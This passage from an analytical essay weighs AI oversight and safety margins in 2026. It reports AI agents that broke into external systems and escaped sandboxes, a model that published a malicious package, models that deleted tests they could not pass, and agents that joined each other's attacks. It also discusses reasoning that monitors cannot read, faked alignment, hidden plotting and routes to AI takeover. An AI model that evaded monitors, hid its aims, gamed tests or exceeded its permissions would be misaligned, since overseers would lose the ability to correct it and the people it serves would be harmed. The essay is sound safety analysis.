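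Some of that drop in flags may only reflect weaker detection, because Astra is also harder to monitor. Tests that score actions avoid some of this difficulty, but their results for Astra conflict. OpenAI built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation behind the Hugging Face attack. Sol tried to break into the surrounding systems in 56 per cent of runs, and Astra never did. A company will naturally work hard to prevent a failure it has just suffered, so this result is better evidence that OpenAI fixed that problem than that Astra is generally restrained. Later in September AISI reported that, in simulations, Astra carried out forbidden software supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. The Next Web reported rates of 29.2 per cent of runs for Astra and 6.3 per cent for Sol, with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off.

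Astra's design may explain part of the decline in readable reasoning. It uses a looped transformer, which passes its internal calculations through the same layers repeatedly, so it can do more of its thinking without writing anything down. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts the effects of AI, urged OpenAI's chief scientist to lead work on an industry standard for readable reasoning.

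OpenAI has tried to regain some time by responding to warnings faster. In July, the company took weeks to understand warnings it already had. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a new system in which lightweight detectors check the model's internal activity at every step and pass suspicious cases to more thorough automated investigators. The company aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of the system detecting a concern. If the concern is a likely breach of an important security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

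A response within an hour would have been fast enough for the agents that spent days working their way into Hugging Face, but too slow for the malicious package that Claude Mythos 5 published, which 15 systems ran in about an hour. The monitors for released versions of Astra can stop a task automatically, which makes more sense for actions that do immediate damage, though they will sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

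Society also has a safety margin in the time between when a dangerous ability first appears in a guarded model and when it appears in one that anyone can download and run without safeguards. AISI found that recent open models matched the cyber abilities of closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was 6 to 10 months. Defenders therefore have less time to find and repair weaknesses before attackers get comparable tools.

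### What AISI expects to happen to oversight

In May 2026, before Astra and the summer's break-ins, AISI published *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a study of the combined effect of these changes. It draws on a literature review and 25 interviews with experts from AI companies, government, charities and universities. It concludes that current methods largely work well on current systems, but that they depend on conditions that are likely to weaken. Newer methods are not yet mature enough to replace them.

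The study divides what overseers can observe into a model's internal activity, its chain of thought, its actions, and its communication with other AI systems. For each, AISI asked which features of today's models make observation possible and how those features could disappear. For example, models currently reason and keep their memories in text, but future ones may store memories as lists of numbers that people can't read. They may also keep learning after release, so that the model in use differs from the one people tested. AISI found more than twenty ways these features could disappear, and some changes had already begun, such as models recognising tests and changing their behaviour.

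"Likely" in the study's ratings means a 55 to 75 per cent chance that a problem will reach the stated severity before AI can fully automate AI research. The ratings are the judgement of AISI's researchers and don't cover systems far more intelligent than people. AISI considers any single pathway uncertain but thinks that the pathways together make decline likely unless somebody intervenes. That is reasonable, because if twenty independent pathways each had a 10 per cent chance of occurring, there would be an 88 per cent chance of at least one occurring. But one pathway might damage only one oversight method, so the chance of losing oversight altogether is much lower.

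The experts disagreed about whether models that reason entirely in their internal state will become the norm, which would remove one of the best sources of warning. Astra is a step in that direction, although it still writes out much of its reasoning. The experts also disagreed about whether watching and blocking a model's actions would be enough to prevent harm if its reasoning became unreadable. Watching actions works less well when the harm isn't obvious, such as when an agent makes a small change to a large program and only the agent knows why.

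Jordan Taylor, who worked on the study, has said more informally that he thinks present oversight is "not great, not terrible", since people can usually catch models that misbehave deliberately, but that overseeing models may be easier now than it will be later. The study recommends that companies leave the most informative signals out of training, so that a model doesn't learn to make them look good. It also recommends that companies state which features of a model their safety claims depend on, and keep checking those features. Otherwise, a safety case that relies on readable reasoning could become invalid without anyone noticing.

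The study is the best available evidence that the time margin will shrink, though it is mostly expert judgement about the future. Astra's monitorability fell four months later, which is one early observation that supports the study.

### Recoverability: the margin with the least evidence

So far companies have stopped their agents, cancelled stolen passwords and repaired the systems that agents entered, but they could not get back the data that agents had copied. No series of measurements shows whether recovery is becoming harder. To make recovery impossible by taking power, a future system would need abilities that current systems have not shown.

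Some changes clearly make recovery harder, though. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but if someone steals the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), the company cannot recall the stolen copy. Protecting the weights therefore also protects the company's ability to recover from a failure. The growing use of AI to build AI makes recovery harder too, because withdrawing a faulty model does not remove the fault if the model has already helped train its successor. And if a model keeps learning while in use, engineers need detailed logs to find out when it stopped being safe, so that they can restore a version from before then.

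### Margins that companies choose

Much of the safety margin depends on companies' decisions. Anthropic once promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that promise in the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

A company that pauses alone may hand the lead to a less careful one, which is a serious argument for promising to pause only when well ahead. But that condition may hardly ever be met. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Such a promise adds little margin in a race that close. Outsiders also lose a commitment they could plan around, even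 if the company later decides to pause anyway.

Companies did pause in 2026, mostly after something had gone wrong. In August OpenAI announced a two-week halt in reinforcement learning for models it meant to release, and it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. OpenAI paused again on about 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and resumed on 1 October.

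A pause restores margin if engineers use it to strengthen safeguards while capability stands still. In the eightfold-margin example, a six-week pause at the start would make the margin last until month 27 instead of month 24, a gain of twice the pause's length. The gain would be larger if the company also moved people from building models to protecting them, and smaller if researchers continued with smaller experiments and caught up afterwards. The pause would not slow the company's competitors.

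Monitoring also adds safety margin, but it takes computing power. OpenAI estimates that its new system uses about 20 per cent as much as the work it monitors. Before July, the company monitored only the activities it thought most dangerous, and not other training and test runs that involved tools. Its use of the extra computing power is good evidence of effort, but a competitor can skip the monitoring and put that computing power into a more capable model.

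OpenAI also restricted Astra's release. At first, only a small group of testers could use the model for advanced security work, with wider access for defenders planned later. Restricted release limits misuse while defenders prepare, but if open models follow about half a year behind, defenders have only months to do so. It also does not limit what a model might do inside the company.

### Where things stood in December 2026

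By early December, OpenAI was training its most capable models again, under stricter isolation and with no internet access. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining (the long first stage in which a model learns from data) by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company first wanted to protect its weights better and improve alignment.

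*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that more than 100 technical staff were moving from capability work to safety projects. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) adds that Anthropic had repaired more than 18,000 internal weaknesses and would extend the delay if security had not improved enough by January. Smaller-scale research continued, and Amodei acknowledged that it would make up for part of the lost time.

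Anthropic also planned to try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the state of the art before using it in research to make later models more capable. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Amodei sees this as a small first step towards a speed limit. Two weeks would give testers some chance to find a fault before it could affect later models, but would not have been enough to find Claude's April break-ins, which went unnoticed for about three months.

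On the same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared safety standards and limits, which would change over time, on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. Amodei argued that only legislation could make every company comply. Until such a law exists, the companies can withdraw most of these measures as freely as they adopted them. At the end of 2026, the companies were spending more on their safety margins than a year earlier, but their systems were also more capable and, in Astra's case, harder to read.

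### Could safety work make the failure worse?

*AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, challenges an assumption most people in this debate share, that stronger safeguards help even if they don't help enough. The subtitle comes from the paper's main example, in which a rock climber is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks you for chalk to improve her grip. With the chalk she will climb higher before she falls, and may die instead of breaking a few bones, so you should refuse.

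The version about AI has four premises:

1. A safety failure will certainly occur. By a failure they mean an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is expected to be when it first fails, the worse the expected outcome.
3. Safety work raises the expected power of AI at the first failure.
4. People should not do what they expect to make things worse.

If all four premises are true, people should not do safety work of this kind. Cappelen and colleagues present this conclusion as a puzzle and invite readers who dislike it to say which premise is false. They don't apply it to sterilising surgical instruments or locking doors, because those precautions don't make instruments or burglars more dangerous.

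Cappelen and colleagues consider three kinds of reply. An optimist rejects the first premise and expects safety to improve faster than danger grows. They answer that every safeguard depends somewhere on fallible people or equipment, which limits how reliable it can be. They add that safety has to be precise, while damage can be done at random, so each further step towards perfect safety is harder than the last. If engineers use AI itself to strengthen safety, its power to protect and its power to harm may grow together, but they argue that sooner or later its power to harm will be greater for a while.

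This supports the claim that failure is possible at any level of capability, but not that it is certain. As with Yampolskiy's theorem, the total risk can stay small if the yearly risk falls fast enough. The argument does not depend on certainty, however. Suppose an early failure does 1 unit of damage and a later one does 10, and that either would end AI development. Safety work that prevents the early failure then does more good than harm only if the later failure has less than a 10 per cent chance of happening.

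Another reply is that we could reduce the damage of a failure, as a net would for the climber. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that such measures can keep up, because undoing harm is usually harder than causing it. They also warn that people who feel protected may build more powerful systems sooner. But they accept ordinary measures of this kind and concede that some safeguards are like handles fixed to the rock, which make a fall less likely and give the climber something to grab. With handles, a fall from higher up may do less damage.

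The third reply, which Cappelen and colleagues call holism, is that the first failure is not all that matters. In their example, a terrorist plans to destroy a village, then a town, then a city, and you can save only the village. Saving it means the first successful attack will be bigger, but it is obviously right. They answer that nobody can be sure a final AI catastrophe is coming, and that an early disaster might lead people to prevent later ones. They agree the case is complicated and admit they have no decisive answer to someone who thinks only a serious failure would make people stop for good.

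This reply weakens the argument most. In the example with 1 and 10 units, if development continues after the early failure and the later one still happens, skipping the safety work leads to 11 units of harm, while doing it leads to 10. The climber's broken bones end her climb, so the argument works for AI only if an early failure stops or greatly changes development. The failures of 2026 led to pauses of weeks and to better monitoring, and then training resumed. But they were far smaller than the failures Cappelen and colleagues have in mind, so a disaster with 10,000 deaths might have a much larger effect.

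Their third premise has some support in the same events. OpenAI released Astra because it judged its new safeguards sufficient, so in that case safety work did contribute to the release. But a pause, a waiting period or a limit on capability holds AI development back, and the argument gives no reason to oppose those measures. People can also learn from deliberate tests without waiting for a real failure. In September, OpenAI found some of the weaknesses in its sandboxes by telling agents to break out while its engineers watched.

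## Whether the record carries over to more capable systems

OpenAI's agents did no lasting harm when they broke out of their sandboxes in September, so engineers could study the escapes and repair the weaknesses. Society also survived the other failures on record and could try again. But the argument from past failures is about systems so capable that people might not get another try. Researchers use the term "first critical try" for the first occasion when a failure of alignment or oversight would be impossible to recover from. They disagree about whether earlier lessons would still hold then, and about whether such an occasion has to come at all.

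### Before and after

Yudkowsky and Soares work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. In the institute's essay *The Problem*, its research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90 per cent unless governments respond aggressively and soon.

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares say the main difficulty is "navigating the gap between before and after". Before the gap, AI systems are too weak to overpower humanity, so engineers can learn from failures. Developers can test their methods only during this period, but the methods have to work after it, when a failure would kill the people who could have learned from it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a spacecraft, which engineers can do little to repair after launch. They accept that engineers sometimes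 get such things right the first time, but only with a solid understanding of what they are building, which they think AI developers lack.

In the comments under *The Problem*, Yudkowsky answered the common objection that AI improves gradually, so there will be no sudden leap. He imagined a city that raises a dragon. The keepers can learn a lot from a baby dragon, but one day they will have to apply those lessons to a dragon that can burn the city down, no matter how quickly it grows up or how many dragons the city has.

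Yudkowsky is right that slow growth in AI capability doesn't remove the need to generalise from safe tests to dangerous uses. But people do this routinely and usually succeed, so the need to generalise doesn't make failure likely.

*If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* gives an example where earlier lessons did not carry over. Thomas Savery patented a steam pump in 1698, and inventors improved on it for decades. Pumps stay in place, so inventors learned nothing about brakes from this work. When Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built a steam-powered vehicle in 1769, he left out brakes and allegedly drove it into a wall. Adding brakes was a simple fix, but even a simple fix is useless if the first crash kills everyone. One reader objected that the essay moves too quickly from saying that a new problem could appear at any step to saying that one is likely at the step that matters.

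### Two dozen changes

Yudkowsky argued in the same thread that failure is likely, using an invented example. In his example, two dozen things change between the conditions in which people can observe a failure and those in which it kills them. Careful researchers notice early signs of twelve changes. They imagine another six in advance and deliberately produce them in tests. Nobody foresees the remaining six. Two-thirds of the researchers' solutions survive those six changes, but one-third fail, and everyone dies.

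He doesn't say how many solutions there are or how they fit together, and the result depends heavily on both. Suppose there are six, and each independently has a two-in-three chance of surviving. If people need all six, their chance is

(2/3)<sup>6</sup> = 64/729, or about 9 per cent.

If any one of the six is enough, their chance is

1 − (1/3)<sup>6</sup> = 728/729, or about 99.9 per cent.

Yudkowsky's version of the argument works only if the solutions are all needed together, since it treats losing a third of them as fatal. A commenter replied that good safeguards should be more like spare parachutes. If several monitors watch for dangerous plans and any one of them can trigger a shutdown, a hostile AI system has to get past all of them.

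Some safeguards can substitute for one another, while others address different faults and are all needed. Monitors can back one another up, provided that somebody acts on the alarm, which OpenAI's staff failed to do in June. But training a model not to lie can't replace training it to respect limits, because a perfectly honest agent could still go where it had been told not to. In practice, there are probably several problems to solve, with more than one safeguard against each. If the same six solutions cover three problems, two for each, the chance that every problem has at least one working solution is (1 − 1/9)<sup>3</sup>, or about 70 per cent.

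All these figures hold only if the six solutions survive or fail independently. If they shared a weakness and always survived or failed together, the chance would be 67 per cent in every version. A 30 per cent chance of extinction would still be appalling, but it is far below MIRI's 90 per cent.

The number of unforeseen changes is just as uncertain. Buck Shlegeris asked why there should be two dozen, since machine learning doesn't normally produce so many large discontinuities. Yudkowsky's examples included AI systems becoming smarter than any individual and then smarter than humanity, each generation of models writing the next, and systems gaining options they never had in training. When Yudkowsky asked whether he expected these changes to be spaced far enough apart that only one thing would break at a time, Shlegeris said he definitely didn't.

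### Which differences matter

Shlegeris's main reply was that not every difference between test conditions and real ones matters. A machine built in America usually works in Australia, even if nobody tested it there. To extend his example, a sundial made for Boston would not work in Melbourne, because the sun crosses the northern sky there and the shadow moves the other way. To predict which machines will fail, we need to know how each one works.

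Shlegeris conceded that the ability to take over would be a relevant difference if an AI system were working against its overseers. This is Karnofsky's King Lear problem, in which a weak system's good behaviour is little guide to what it would do with real power. Shlegeris therefore wants developers to establish, before their systems can take over, that the systems aren't working against them. If they can, he sees much less reason to expect trouble when the systems become powerful.

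Whether developers can prepare may depend on when AI systems start plotting and when those systems become able to win. AI systems might start plotting long before they could win, just as a person is clever enough to plot against humanity but not to overpower it. Developers could then catch weak plotters and test remedies. If plotting starts only long after AI systems have surpassed people, developers will have had very capable and honest systems to help them prepare. The worst case is that AI systems start plotting at about the time they become able to win. Shlegeris sees no strong reason to expect this, though very fast progress would make it more likely.

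Boaz Barak takes a similar view in *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*. He expects accidents to grow larger long before one could kill everyone. He argues that developers would get no warning only if a model acquired secret aims, cared about nothing except taking over the world, and identified with later models strongly enough to wait for them to act. The failures of 2026 fit his expectation of growing accidents fairly well. Barak also worried that people might explain such failures away.

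A commenter under Barak's essay described a harder case. Suppose AI systems above a certain level of ability can reliably hide their plotting, but can't take over until they reach a much higher level. Developers can then study only the plotters that are bad at hiding, and those may differ in important ways from the good ones. A long interval between the two levels, which Shlegeris finds reassuring, would then mean that the remedies had to keep working on systems far more capable than any they had been tested on. This is a serious problem for his plan to practise on weak plotters, although it arises only if models become good at hiding before developers have learned much from the ones that are bad at it.

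### A satellite with a test mode

Another commenter on MIRI's essay restated Yudkowsky's point by comparing cars with satellites. Car makers crash-test near-exact copies of the cars they sell, so their tests are good evidence. Testing satellites is harder, because makers can put a satellite in a vacuum chamber but can't remove the gravity, and they would have to run a copy for four years to find a fault that appears in the fourth. Many satellites fail, though many also work first time.

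An advanced AI system might be even harder to test, because it would know whether an opportunity to take over was real. The commenter imagined a satellite with significantly different software for its "test mode" and "launch mode". By law, engineers can use only test mode on the ground and only launch mode in space. They could remove every bug they found in test mode and still not know what the satellite would do after launch.

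Developers could try to stage opportunities so convincing that the system couldn't tell them from real ones. The commenter doubted this would work on a superintelligence. Shlegeris replied that developers can do it with weaker systems and improve their methods on those.

Today's models often recognise tests, but they can't reliably tell them from real use. When Mythos 5 published its malicious package, it mistook real use for a test. Developers can therefore still learn something from staged opportunities to misbehave, though they will learn less if later models get better at telling the difference.

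### Whether a first critical try has to come

In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, Joe Carlsmith points out that lacking a second chance doesn't make failure likely. If a new bottle of water contained a deadly poison, you wouldn't get a second chance after drinking it, but hardly anyone worries about this because poison is so unlikely. Someone who fears a first critical try with AI therefore has to show that failure on that try is reasonably probable.

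Carlsmith adds that people sometimes get complex projects such as the Moon landing right the first time, by practising in situations that are less dangerous but similar enough to teach them what they need. Two months before Apollo 11 landed, the crew of Apollo 10 flew a lander to within about 15 kilometres of the lunar surface and came back. For Carlsmith, much of the worry about AI is that such practice might not work. Unlike the Moon, an AI system working against its overseers might behave differently during rehearsals. His analysis and Shlegeris's therefore both depend heavily on whether AI systems will be adversaries.

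Carlsmith also asks whether people could avoid a critical try. He ties the idea to a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning that AI systems could kill or disempower all humans if they tried. He distinguishes four kinds of this advantage.

| Kind of advantage | What it means | How people might avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI agent could take over without help from other agents | Keep the rest of the world strong enough to resist any single agent |
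| Coordination | A group of agents could take over together and would be able to coordinate | Depend less on AI agents for defence, and stop agents from coordinating |
| Short-term correlation | People would lose power if many agents sought it within a short period, even without coordinating | Hard to avoid, because stopping coordination isn't enough |
| Long-term correlation | The same would happen if many agents sought power over a long period | Notice and correct each attempt before the next one |

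Carlsmith thinks people should try to avoid the unilateral kind, and might succeed, by spreading power widely and continually improving defences. But those defences could create the coordination kind. If only a superintelligent defender can stop a superintelligent hacker, people will come to depend on many powerful agents that restrain one another but might together be able to overpower everyone. The agents would still need a way to coordinate, and people could use simpler tools and verified software for some of the defence. Carlsmith thinks people may be able to stop moderately superhuman systems from coordinating, but would find it difficult with much more capable ones.

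AI agents could try to escape human control at around the same time without having agreed to. Suppose one agent escapes and starts gathering resources on servers in one country, and later an unrelated agent does the same in another. People may have dealt with the first escape before the second if the two are six months apart, but they may not cope if the gap is only days. A war or natural disaster could tempt many agents to try at once, and one agent's attempt could encourage others to join in.

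In July, agents on OpenAI's message board joined one another's attack in much this way. They were far from able to take over anything, but the episode suggests that companies already find it hard to stop agents from coordinating.

If no AI system or group of systems ever gained such an advantage, people could keep learning from their mistakes, as they have in aviation. Carlsmith thinks that some group of agents will probably gain one if development continues unabated. He also warns that we may not know when the first critical try is happening, so people could keep relying on the record after it stops being a good guide.

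### Why tests can't rule out betrayal

Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, goes further and argues that no amount of safety testing could settle the matter. His 2025 Scientific American article, *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, summarises a proof he published in *AI & Society*. A language model can encounter an unlimited number of situations, and testers can try only a tiny share of them. The most important situation is one in which a model actually has power over humanity, and testers have never tried it because no model has had that power.

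Arvan compares two rules that a model might have learned. One is to tell humans the truth. The other is to tell humans the truth until it gains power over them at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then lie. Everything observed before that date fits both rules equally well, so Arvan concludes that research couldn't have shown which one the model had learned. That date has passed without a model taking power, but he could use a later date or none.

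Arvan's argument resembles a puzzle that the philosopher Nelson Goodman published in the 1950s. Call a thing "grue" if it is green and someone examined it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and nobody did. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence seems to support both the prediction that emeralds dug up after that date will be green and the prediction that they will be blue. But nobody expects them to be blue. We could invent the same kind of alternative prediction about aspirin, bridges or an old friend. If Arvan's argument showed that nobody can have good reason to trust a well-tested AI system, it would also rule out good reason to trust anything else.

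The same argument applies to a model that lies in every test. It might have learned to lie until it gains power and then tell the truth. No test could rule that out either, but we would be foolish to rely on it. Arvan's proof therefore supports the conclusion that tests can't make anyone certain how a model will behave. It doesn't show that betrayal is likely or that tests are useless.

Arvan has a better reason to treat AI as a special case. Unlike an emerald, a system whose aims conflict with ours would benefit from hiding them until it was strong. But researchers can investigate whether training produces such aims and how well models conceal things. They can also look inside a model, where two rules that produce the same behaviour may look different. Arvan replies that there are always infinitely many harmful concepts a model might learn later. That again rules out certainty, but inspection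 could still provide useful evidence.

His remedy is to treat AI systems as society treats people, with incentives for good behaviour and police and military force to deter bad behaviour. Deterrence also depends on induction, since a threat that has always worked might stop working. It also requires people to remain stronger than the systems they are deterring. His remedy would fail if a superintelligence became stronger than people, which is the same situation he says tests can't cover.

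### The problem nobody has faced yet

Evan Hubinger's *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* gives more specific reasons why recent successes might not last. He wrote it for colleagues at Anthropic and published an adapted version in November 2025. He considers most current models pretty well aligned but remains very worried about future ones.

When people can read a record of what a model did and tell whether it was wrong, they can fix the fault and check the result. Hubinger thinks the hardest part of oversight begins when the system is smarter than they are and its mistakes are too subtle for them to catch. He says developers have not really encountered this yet. They sometimes need AI to help them read the records, but only because there is so much text, not because the model's actions are beyond human understanding.

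Developers have found models with bad aims, but Hubinger calls this the easy version of the problem. Those models wrote their bad reasons in their chain of thought, and testers could bring out their bad behaviour with invented scenarios. Ten months later, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor.

Hubinger worries most about training models on long tasks in the real world, such as running a company. To do well, a model may learn to gather money and influence and to pursue long-term goals of its own. It would then have a reason to fake good behaviour so that developers didn't change those goals. Once it did, training that rewards good results would no longer correct the goals, since the results would already look right. In early 2024, Hubinger gave this a 20 to 25 per cent chance of being a catastrophic problem. When he wrote the essay, he thought companies had not yet done enough of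 this training to find out whether it would be.

By contrast, he has become less worried that pretraining would produce a dangerous system by itself. He once put the chance of catastrophe from this at 5 to 10 per cent and now puts it at 1 to 5 per cent, because companies made their models much larger and the problem didn't appear. That record of success was informative because developers had faced the danger. A similar record would be much weaker evidence about long-task training if companies have barely begun it.

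Hubinger wants researchers to prepare for problems they haven't met by deliberately training faulty models, called model organisms. Because the researchers know what the fault is, they can check whether their methods find and remove it. This is one of the closest things AI safety has to a rehearsal, though a planted fault may be easier to find than one that develops by itself.

### Letting AI researchers solve it

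Jan Leike agrees that nobody has solved the hard part. In *Alignment is not solved*, he explains that once people no longer understand what a model is doing, improving it will feel like chasing a score on a test they can't look at and don't fully trust. But he thinks people only need to build an AI system that is as good at alignment research as they are and that they trust to do it well, rather than align a superintelligence themselves. They could check its work because alignment research is their own field. Leike reasons that if people can solve the problem, a system of equal ability can too.

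At the beginning of 2026, Leike thought such a system was close. Claude was writing almost all of his team's research code and reading most of the transcripts. But the team had made little progress on what he calls hard fuzzy tasks, which have no clear measure of success. He counts automated alignment research among them. He hopes to make progress by turning more of the research into measurable problems, and by having models try many ideas and repeat the most interesting experiments. Later that year, the automated researchers that Chen and colleagues tested did well when they had a measure to improve, which supports the first part of his plan.

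A reader of Leike's essay objected that AIs doing research would all make the same mistakes. Human science corrects itself partly because different groups make different errors and criticise one another. If one model or a few closely related models did most of the research, a subtle error in judgement could spread through the whole field with nobody in a position to notice. People could not check the judgement separately, because it is part of every stage of the work, including choosing which graph to draw and deciding which result looks odd.

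This objection is strong because it doesn't depend on deception. It also applies directly to Leike's idea of repeating experiments, since copies of a model tend to share its mistakes. Human reviewers would help, but they would be least able to judge the research that went furthest beyond their own.

Hubinger calls using AIs as researchers a very good plan but doesn't want people to wait for it. The AI has to be aligned first, which might require solving some of the hard problems it is meant to solve. The AI might also need more time than companies in a race would allow.

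In *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, Josh Clymer, an AI safety researcher, breaks the problem into small steps. Developers would first train AI agents that reliably follow instructions on research projects that would take a person a year. These agents would build successors that people can trust with two-year projects, those successors would build agents for four-year projects, and so on. No generation would have to align a system much smarter than itself. Checking the work would get harder, but Clymer expects the labour available for checking to grow too. He imagines running 10,000 AI researchers at ten times human speed, which would provide 100,000 years of work in one year.

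Ten doublings would take the agents from one-year projects to thousand-year ones. If each handover had an independent 99 per cent chance of preserving alignment, the chance of preserving it through all ten would be about 90 per cent. At 95 per cent for each handover, it would be about 60 per cent. Clymer hopes that losses won't accumulate this way, because an AI system that mostly follows instructions will help build one that follows them better. But adding more generations won't correct a blind spot that they all share.

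Yudkowsky and Soares reject plans to have AI solve alignment. They argue in their book that a system capable of this would have to be smarter than humanity's geniuses, and would therefore be too dangerous to trust before somebody had solved alignment. Clymer answers that he needs only agents that people can trust with one-year research projects, in conditions similar to their training. That is a much smaller step than trusting a system with control of the world. But the first generation of these agents must already be trustworthy on work that involves judgements people find hard to check, and he admits that it might not be.

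### If the record doesn't carry over

If experience with weak systems is not evidence about powerful ones, pessimists can't cite the attack on Hugging Face as a reason to expect failure, just as optimists can't cite the repairs of 2025 as a reason to expect success. Barak calls Yudkowsky and Soares's view "anti empirical" because they could dismiss any good result as coming from before the gap. To be consistent, they would have to dismiss bad results from that period too.

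Suppose someone thinks oversight has a 50 per cent chance of eventually failing, and would raise this to 80 per cent after a bad record if they were sure the record was relevant. If they think there is only a 25 per cent chance that it is relevant, they should raise their estimate to 57.5 per cent. Similarly, a good record that would have lowered the estimate to 20 per cent should lower it to only 42.5 per cent.

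Pessimists can reply that failure at an easy task may be better evidence about a hard task than success is. Someone who can't lift 50 kilograms can't lift 100, but someone who can lift 50 may still be unable to lift 100. When Barak asked what evidence would change his critics' minds, one asked for near-zero failure on the safety tasks that current models can do. This critic saw methods failing in easy cases and didn't believe they would work in much harder ones.

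That inference is reasonable when the method stays the same and the task gets harder in every relevant way. But developers change their methods, and some failures have causes that needn't get worse as models become more capable. For instance, somebody connected Anthropic's test machines to the internet by mistake, and engineers can check a connection however capable the model is. The lifting argument applies better to the agents that recognised they were attacking a real company and continued anyway.

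Yudkowsky also appealed to the record in his exchange with Shlegeris. He pointed out that Claude Sonnet was deleting tests it couldn't pass instead of fixing the code, and asked how many new failures people would have to see before they expected another. Shlegeris answered that such reward hacking was a poor example of a surprise, because many people, including Yudkowsky, had predicted it years earlier. He said he would start to expect new surprises if every tenfold increase in computing power brought some strange behaviour that researchers couldn't find in weaker models even when they went back and looked.

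Researchers could carry out that check by testing a model's predecessors whenever it surprised them. If the earlier models usually showed the same behaviour, weaker models would be a better guide to stronger ones than they had seemed, and people would have missed the behaviour mainly because of how they looked for it. Otherwise, more capable models would be failing in new ways. Yudkowsky replied that what people could have discovered is irrelevant, because they die if they miss one essential truth, even if they could have found it. His standard is better for predicting what careless companies will do, while Shlegeris's is better for judging whether careful work could succeed.

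A pessimist who thinks the record doesn't carry over needs other reasons to expect failure. Yudkowsky and Soares offer some, including that training will produce aims nobody intended, that a capable system with such aims will hide them, and that it will be strong enough to win once it stops hiding them. A commenter defending their confidence against Clymer asked for the last digit of 139!, the product of every whole number from 1 to 139. It must be 0, because one of the numbers being multiplied is 10, though someone who hadn't noticed this might give each digit a one-in-ten chance. Reasoning alone can sometimes justify near-certainty about something nobody has observed, but only if every step is sound. Shlegeris, Carlsmith and Clymer all take the danger seriously but think the steps from training to takeover are much less secure than that.
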